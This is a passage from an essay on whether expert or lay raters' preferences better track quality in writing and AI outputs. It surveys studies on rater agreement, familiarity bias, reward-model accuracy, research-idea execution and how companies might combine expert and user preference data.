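Chakrabarty and Dhillon measured agreement with κ (kappa), which is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. On writing quality, κ ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 among experts and from 0.07 to 0.22 among lay judges. If judges chose each side equally often, these values would mean that two experts agreed on about 70 to 84 per cent of pairs and two lay judges on about 54 to 61 per cent.

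The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay judges tended to praise passages that flowed well or were easy to follow, and they called passages moving or beautiful without explaining why. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. Experts wrote more, averaging 126 words to the lay judges' 79, and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the rhythm, and they objected to repetition and overwriting.

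The experts' detailed reasons and higher agreement suggest that they were responding to specific features of the passages. But Daniel and Edith also agree, and could surely explain why. Two experts who compared imitations of Annie Ernaux both marked one down for explaining too much. They may have noticed a real fault or applied a rule from their training, since "Show, don't tell" is an old slogan of American writing programmes. One of the writers said in an interview that students arrive at these programmes having read all the same books.

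The human passages came from people with the same training as the expert judges, so the judges could have preferred them partly because they liked the house style they shared. Judges trained in another country might have shown a weaker preference.

### What the reversal says about snobbery

The passages were unlabeled, so prejudice against the label "AI" can't explain why experts preferred human writing. But the experts may have recognized AI text anyway. One of the writers, who often edits school essays, claimed to be good at spotting AI-generated ones and said AI writing was not usually enjoyable. If clichés revealed which passages the prompted models wrote, experts might have marked those passages down because they came from a machine.

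Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrases that experts had used to tell AI from human writing. The reversal could therefore have happened because experts dislike clichés, or because they dislike AI writing and could no longer recognize it as easily. To separate these explanations, we could ask people to write passages with the same clichés, then have experts rate each passage and guess who wrote it. If the experts marked down a clichéd passage even when they believed a person had written it, they would be responding to the clichés.

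The reversal counts against the strongest form of the snobbery objection, that experts' preferences hardly depend on the objects they judge. The experts' choices changed when the passages changed, producing a result that upset many of them. One said afterwards, "You want to always be picking the person."

After learning that they had chosen AI passages in the blind comparison, several writers said that the value of writing lies in its process, its intention or the human experience behind it. They may be right, as Dutton may be right that we should admire a forgery less. But they said this only after seeing the result, and they had been asked which passage was better written. Their reply is a reason to read books by people, but it doesn't show that the human passages had better sentences.

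The reversal is weaker evidence that the experts' preferences track quality. The fine-tuned models imitated authors whom teachers in writing programmes admire, so they may have produced more of what the judges had learned to like. A harder test would use accomplished authors from a tradition the judges had never studied. If experts still preferred close imitations of those authors to clumsier ones, a taste learned from their own reading lists would not explain that preference well.

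### Perception and priority

When an expert and a lay judge choose different passages, they may have noticed different things, or noticed the same things and weighed them differently. In one of Chakrabarty and Dhillon's pairs, an expert liked a passage for its idiosyncratic voice and internet slang, while a lay judge found it conversational and hard to follow. Both seem to have noticed the voice, but only the expert counted it in the passage's favour.

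Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, call these two parts of a judgment perception and prioritization. Perception means comparing two texts on a particular attribute, such as clarity or detail. Priority is how much each attribute counts towards the overall choice. In their model, a judge prefers text a with probability

P(a preferred to b) = σ(c + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

where each d records which text has more of an attribute, each w is the weight the judge gives it, and c is a constant. The function σ turns the total into a probability, as it does in the Bradley-Terry formula.

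Suppose poem a is one point more original than poem b, and b is one point clearer. Edith weights originality at 1.5 and clarity at 0.5, and Frank does the reverse. With c at zero, Edith's total is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so she chooses a about 73 per cent of the time. Frank's total is −1, so he chooses a about 27 per cent of the time. They disagree about which poem is better even though they agree on how original and clear each one is.

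Cao and colleagues tested 21 AI judges on 50,013 pairs of answers and 87 attributes. They excluded two judges whose attribute comparisons depended heavily on which answer came first. When two of the remaining 19 preferred different answers, they still agreed 85.9 per cent of the time about which answer had more of an attribute. In one case, the judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home workout plans they preferred. All 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent answer found the other plan more insightful.

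This average includes many attributes on which judges easily agree. When judges preferred different answers, they agreed about factual accuracy only 64.2 per cent of the time and about the correctness of the final answer only 66.0 per cent. So AI judges do differ in perception, especially on attributes that matter greatly to quality.

There is much less evidence about people. Seven raters compared 21 pairs of answers that Cao and colleagues had selected because AI judges disagreed about them. The raters agreed on the better answer 57.6 per cent of the time and on the answers' attributes 92.8 per cent of the time. But they judged only two or three attributes per pair, and Cao and colleagues don't present them as experts, so we can't tell whether experts and lay readers differ in the same way.

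People's priorities may also be less stable than those of AI judges. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes raters who judge by whichever attribute happens to stand out when two answers each have strengths and weaknesses. After catching a factual mistake, a rater might care more about accuracy in the next pair than she did earlier.

The distinction helps with the question of learned taste because we can often check what someone perceives. If Edith says one poem has more clichés than another, we can ask her to point them out, and Frank may then see them too. It is much harder to check how much a cliché should count. Her tutor could have taught her both what to notice and what to value, so she might judge very well which poem is more original and still give originality too much weight.

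Experimenters could mark the clichés in each passage, without calling them faults, and ask Chakrabarty and Dhillon's lay judges to choose again. If the judges moved towards the experts' choices, they had probably missed the clichés the first time. If they saw the clichés and kept their preferences, their disagreement with the experts would be about how much clichés matter.

### Novelty, for experts and for crowds

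Experts might be expected to perceive originality better than other people. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) paid 26 professional writers to read human and AI passages closely and mark phrases in them. The human passages came from fiction in the *New Yorker*. A phrase counted as creative if a writer found that it was novel and made sense both by itself and in context.

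Researchers often measure novelty by how rarely a sequence of words occurs in a large collection of text. Among the quarter of phrases that were most novel by this measure, about 91 per cent of ratings did not count the phrase as creative. GPT-5 wrote of a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs", a rare phrase that made no sense to one writer in context. But a writer found "Even when you're here, you're not here" creative, although its words are ordinary. The writers evidently considered more than how unusual the language was.

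The odds of a phrase counting as creative were about half as high for AI phrases as for human ones. This held for two small open models and for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, although only five passages came from each of the last two.

The writers agreed with each other only slightly more than if they had each marked the same share of phrases at random. Saakyan and colleagues report agreement of 0.78 on novelty, using a version of κ that assumes judges would choose each answer equally often by chance. But the writers marked only about 7 per cent of phrases as novel. Marking 7 per cent at random would have led them to agree on 87 per cent of phrases (0.93² + 0.07²), which gives 0.74 on the same measure. For whether a phrase made sense in its context, the reported figure is 0.72 and random marking would give 0.71. The writers' marks, taken together, separate human from AI writing, but one writer's opinion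 of a phrase is a weak predictor of another's.

Saakyan and colleagues also compared expert preferences with those of the public. They had GPT-5 count the novel and ill-fitting phrases in each text, then checked whether the counts predicted which text people chose. The experts had chosen between imitations by writers and imitations by AI. The public's choices came from LMArena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two AI models.

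Novelty predicted the experts' choices with a coefficient of 0.63 (standard error 0.26) and the public's with 0.21 (standard error 0.11). The public was less likely to choose texts with more ill-fitting phrases, but these phrases showed no effect among experts. The two groups judged different pairs of texts, which makes both comparisons uncertain. The difference between the novelty coefficients could also easily be due to chance. Experts may still mind ill-fitting phrases, because GPT-5 counted them and was poor at finding the ones human writers had identified. It may have missed those that bothered the experts.

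### Removing the errors

A reward model that has only learned to spot mistakes may seem to have learned good taste. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Correctness* with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese. They removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the request, as well as pairs whose lengths differed greatly. Eleven annotators, after eight hours of training, scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the set only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

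Four standard reward models, which read a text and output a score, picked the annotators' choice only 52.7 per cent of the time on average. General-purpose language models acting as judges did little better, at 53.9 per cent. According to Ying and colleagues, reward models reach 95 per cent on an older test that emphasizes safety, factual errors and following instructions.

Results varied among the four reward models. One reached 62.6 per cent in English, well above chance, while another was built for mathematics, so there was little reason to expect it to do well. Two of the models have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying mistake, but leaving out one set would raise the average only to 53.5 per cent.

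Ying and colleagues put more weight on a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses, which scored 81.8 per cent in English and 73.3 per cent in Chinese. But two other models that also reason first scored only 56.8 and 62.5 per cent in English, so reasoning isn't enough by itself.

If a company buys expert preferences about fiction and many of the pairs contain mistakes, its reward model can predict most of the experts' choices by penalizing the mistakes, and learn almost nothing about why they prefer one story without mistakes to another. These results don't show whether the annotators' preferences tracked quality. Ying and colleagues removed the pairs on which the annotators disagreed most, and the annotators had discussed their disagreements as a group during training, which might have taught them a common taste.

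A reward model may make the same choices as experts for different reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared experts' reasons for their choices with those AI models gave for the same choices. In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The expert preferred one response because it kept to the limit and named the game. The model o3 chose the same response for much the same reasons. The smaller o3-mini also chose it, but because it included emojis and a claim that it kept to the limit.

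o3-mini chose the same response as the expert, but not for the expert's reasons, and it might well have chosen the other response if the emojis had been in that one instead. Even the best models that Wang and colleagues tested identified only about 40 per cent of the reasons humans gave. Rewarding a model for correct reasons as well as correct choices raised the share it identified from 25 to 37 per cent.

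This is a good argument for collecting reasons along with choices, although experts' reasons aren't always reliable. Mill's judges needed habits of self-observation, and an expert may choose a story because it is familiar but say they chose it for its imagery.

### A bias towards familiar text

Familiarity may affect a whole body of preference data. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues argue that human raters favour typical text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues found raters tended to prefer answers to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even between answers matched for correctness. (A base model has been trained to predict text from a large collection of writing, but not yet on people's preferences.) This fits the mere exposure effect, which suggests that people like text more when it resembles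 what they have read before.

A small bias of this kind can have a large effect after training. Suppose two endings for a story are equally good, and a model writes the familiar one 80 per cent of the time and the strange one 20 per cent. Suppose also that the raters' bias adds 0.5 × log p to each ending's score, where p is the model's original probability of writing it. If the penalty for drifting from the original model also has a weight of 0.5, training squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. The familiar ending then appears 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94 per cent of the time, and hiring more raters with the same bias wouldn't change that.

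Typical text may sometimes deserve its higher ratings. Zhang and colleagues matched answers for correctness, but the more probable answer could still have been clearer. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier research in which generated text was worse when it was either very improbable or very probable. Saakyan and colleagues' chairs are an example of improbable text that is bad.

Experts may be less subject to this bias, since they complained about clichés that lay judges let pass. But one of Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts worried about having looked mainly for readability and therefore choosing the easier passage over the more unusual one. A direct test would give experts and lay readers the same pairs, matched for clarity as well as correctness, and compare how strongly each group prefers the more probable text.

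Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no new raters. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains it, the user asks the model for several answers, each with a probability, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. This can bring back strange endings that training had nearly eliminated, but it doesn't show which of them are good.

### When somebody carries out the idea

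Expert judgments of research ideas can be checked more quickly than judgments of fiction, because somebody can carry out the ideas. Earlier studies found that experts judged AI-generated research ideas more novel than ideas from human experts. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either an expert or a language model. The researchers carried out the projects, and reviewers scored the results.

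The scores of the AI ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the figures:

| Change in average score after execution | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78. That difference may be due to chance, but the AI ideas had clearly lost their lead. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI ideas went to weaker researchers.

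The later scores are still opinions, but reviewers could examine the experiments before giving them, while the earlier scores were partly guesses about how the experiments would turn out. Comparing the two sets therefore gives an estimate of how much of a group's preference is a shared mistake, which can't be measured from the first ratings alone. Relative to the human ideas, the reviewers had overestimated the effectiveness of the AI ideas by about 1.8 points. A reward model trained on the first set of scores would have learned to give high scores to ideas that look effective on paper.

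The reviewers were right, on average, about how effective the human ideas would be. Perhaps a detailed, confident proposal is a good sign when a person writes it, because writing one usually requires understanding the problem. A language model can supply the detail without that understanding. If so, experts' skill may depend on the kind of work they learned to judge, and may become less reliable as training changes what a model writes.

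The size of the error is uncertain because there were only 43 projects. Reviewers may already have become more sceptical of AI proposals, and newer models may produce ideas that hold up better when carried out. But the method would still work with new reviewers and new models.

### Fields with and without a check

Fields differ in how much an outcome can tell us about the experts who rate answers.

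| Field | Possible check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | The results of carrying them out | Whether the question was worth asking |
| Legal answers | Whether the statute exists, how a court rules | Whether the client understood the advice |
| Health answers | A confirmed diagnosis, the patient's recovery | How to balance frankness and reassurance |
| Fiction | Whether the plot is consistent, whether people read it decades later | Whether a scene is moving |

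Every field in the table has some check but leaves something open, so the fields differ in degree. Motwani and colleagues group health answers with short fiction as fields without a ground truth. Whether a patient recovers is a fact, but an AI developer rarely learns what happened to the person who asked a question, so it often has to rely on what doctors or other raters think of the answer.

Raters may agree just as often in fields where their judgments can't be checked as in fields where they can. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts would agree on up to about 84 per cent of pairs if they chose each side equally often. People who rejudged legal answers for Huang and colleagues' benchmark agreed with the earlier verdicts about 80 per cent of the time. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think that lawyers agree more because law has more facts to check.

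A check can also help decide how much weight each attribute deserves. Cao and colleagues kept each AI judge's comparisons of attributes fixed and recalculated the weights to match a set of reference verdicts. Agreement rose for all 21 judges, from an average of 66.5 to 72.0 per cent. Many of the reference verdicts were only people's preferences, so matching them doesn't make a judge more correct. But if the references were the results of executed research projects, the same calculation would show how much weight novelty deserves in a proposal, while for fiction we would still have to decide that weight ourselves.

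Experts can learn from outcomes too. A doctor who hears that a diagnosis was wrong has a reason to weigh the symptoms differently next time. A student of fiction mostly hears what teachers and editors think, so her priorities may come to match theirs whether or not theirs are right.

### Experts, users or both

A company has to choose whose preferences to train on. Experts can notice mistakes that would mislead most users. For example, a tenant may prefer the friendlier of two answers without knowing that it cites a repealed law. Experts also agree with each other about writing quality more than lay raters do, so a company needs fewer of them to estimate what the group prefers.

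Users know some things that experts don't, such as whether they understood an answer or enjoyed a story. If a company sells light fiction to people who read on the train, their enjoyment is a large part of what it is trying to produce. Mill would say that many of these readers are not competent to rank the pleasures of light fiction against those of difficult novels. Even if he is right, the company could still be wrong to give them difficult novels they didn't ask for.

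But users' votes measure more than understanding or enjoyment. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a website on which the French government collects people's choices between AI answers. The paper warns that an answer's style can influence votes in a way that is hard to separate from real preference. It also warns that people may think better of an answer because it arrived quickly, which may matter to them but doesn't improve the advice.

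The simplest way to use both groups is to train one reward model on all their choices. Suppose 80 per cent of experts prefer story a to story b, and 45 per cent of users do. If a company hires equal numbers of each, story a wins with 62.5 per cent of the choices. If only one rater in ten is an expert, story a gets 48.5 per cent and loses. Story a wins only if more than one rater in seven is an expert, so the hiring budget determines which story wins, perhaps without anyone at the company knowing it.

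Keeping the groups separate avoids this. The company would train one reward model on experts' choices and another on users', and then decide openly how to combine them. For legal or medical questions, it could reject any answer experts consider wrong and use users' preferences to choose among the rest. For fiction, it could give users' enjoyment more weight by default and offer a version trained on experts' choices to readers who want to develop their taste or are curious about what critics enjoy.

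Two reward models cost more than one, and somebody still has to choose how much each counts. Pooling the data doesn't avoid that choice, because it also gives each group a weight, though a hidden one. With separate scores, the company can also see where the groups disagree and ask whether users missed a fault that experts noticed, or saw it and didn't care. If users missed it, the experts' choice is probably the better guide to what those users would want. If they didn't care, the company would need another reason to side with the experts.
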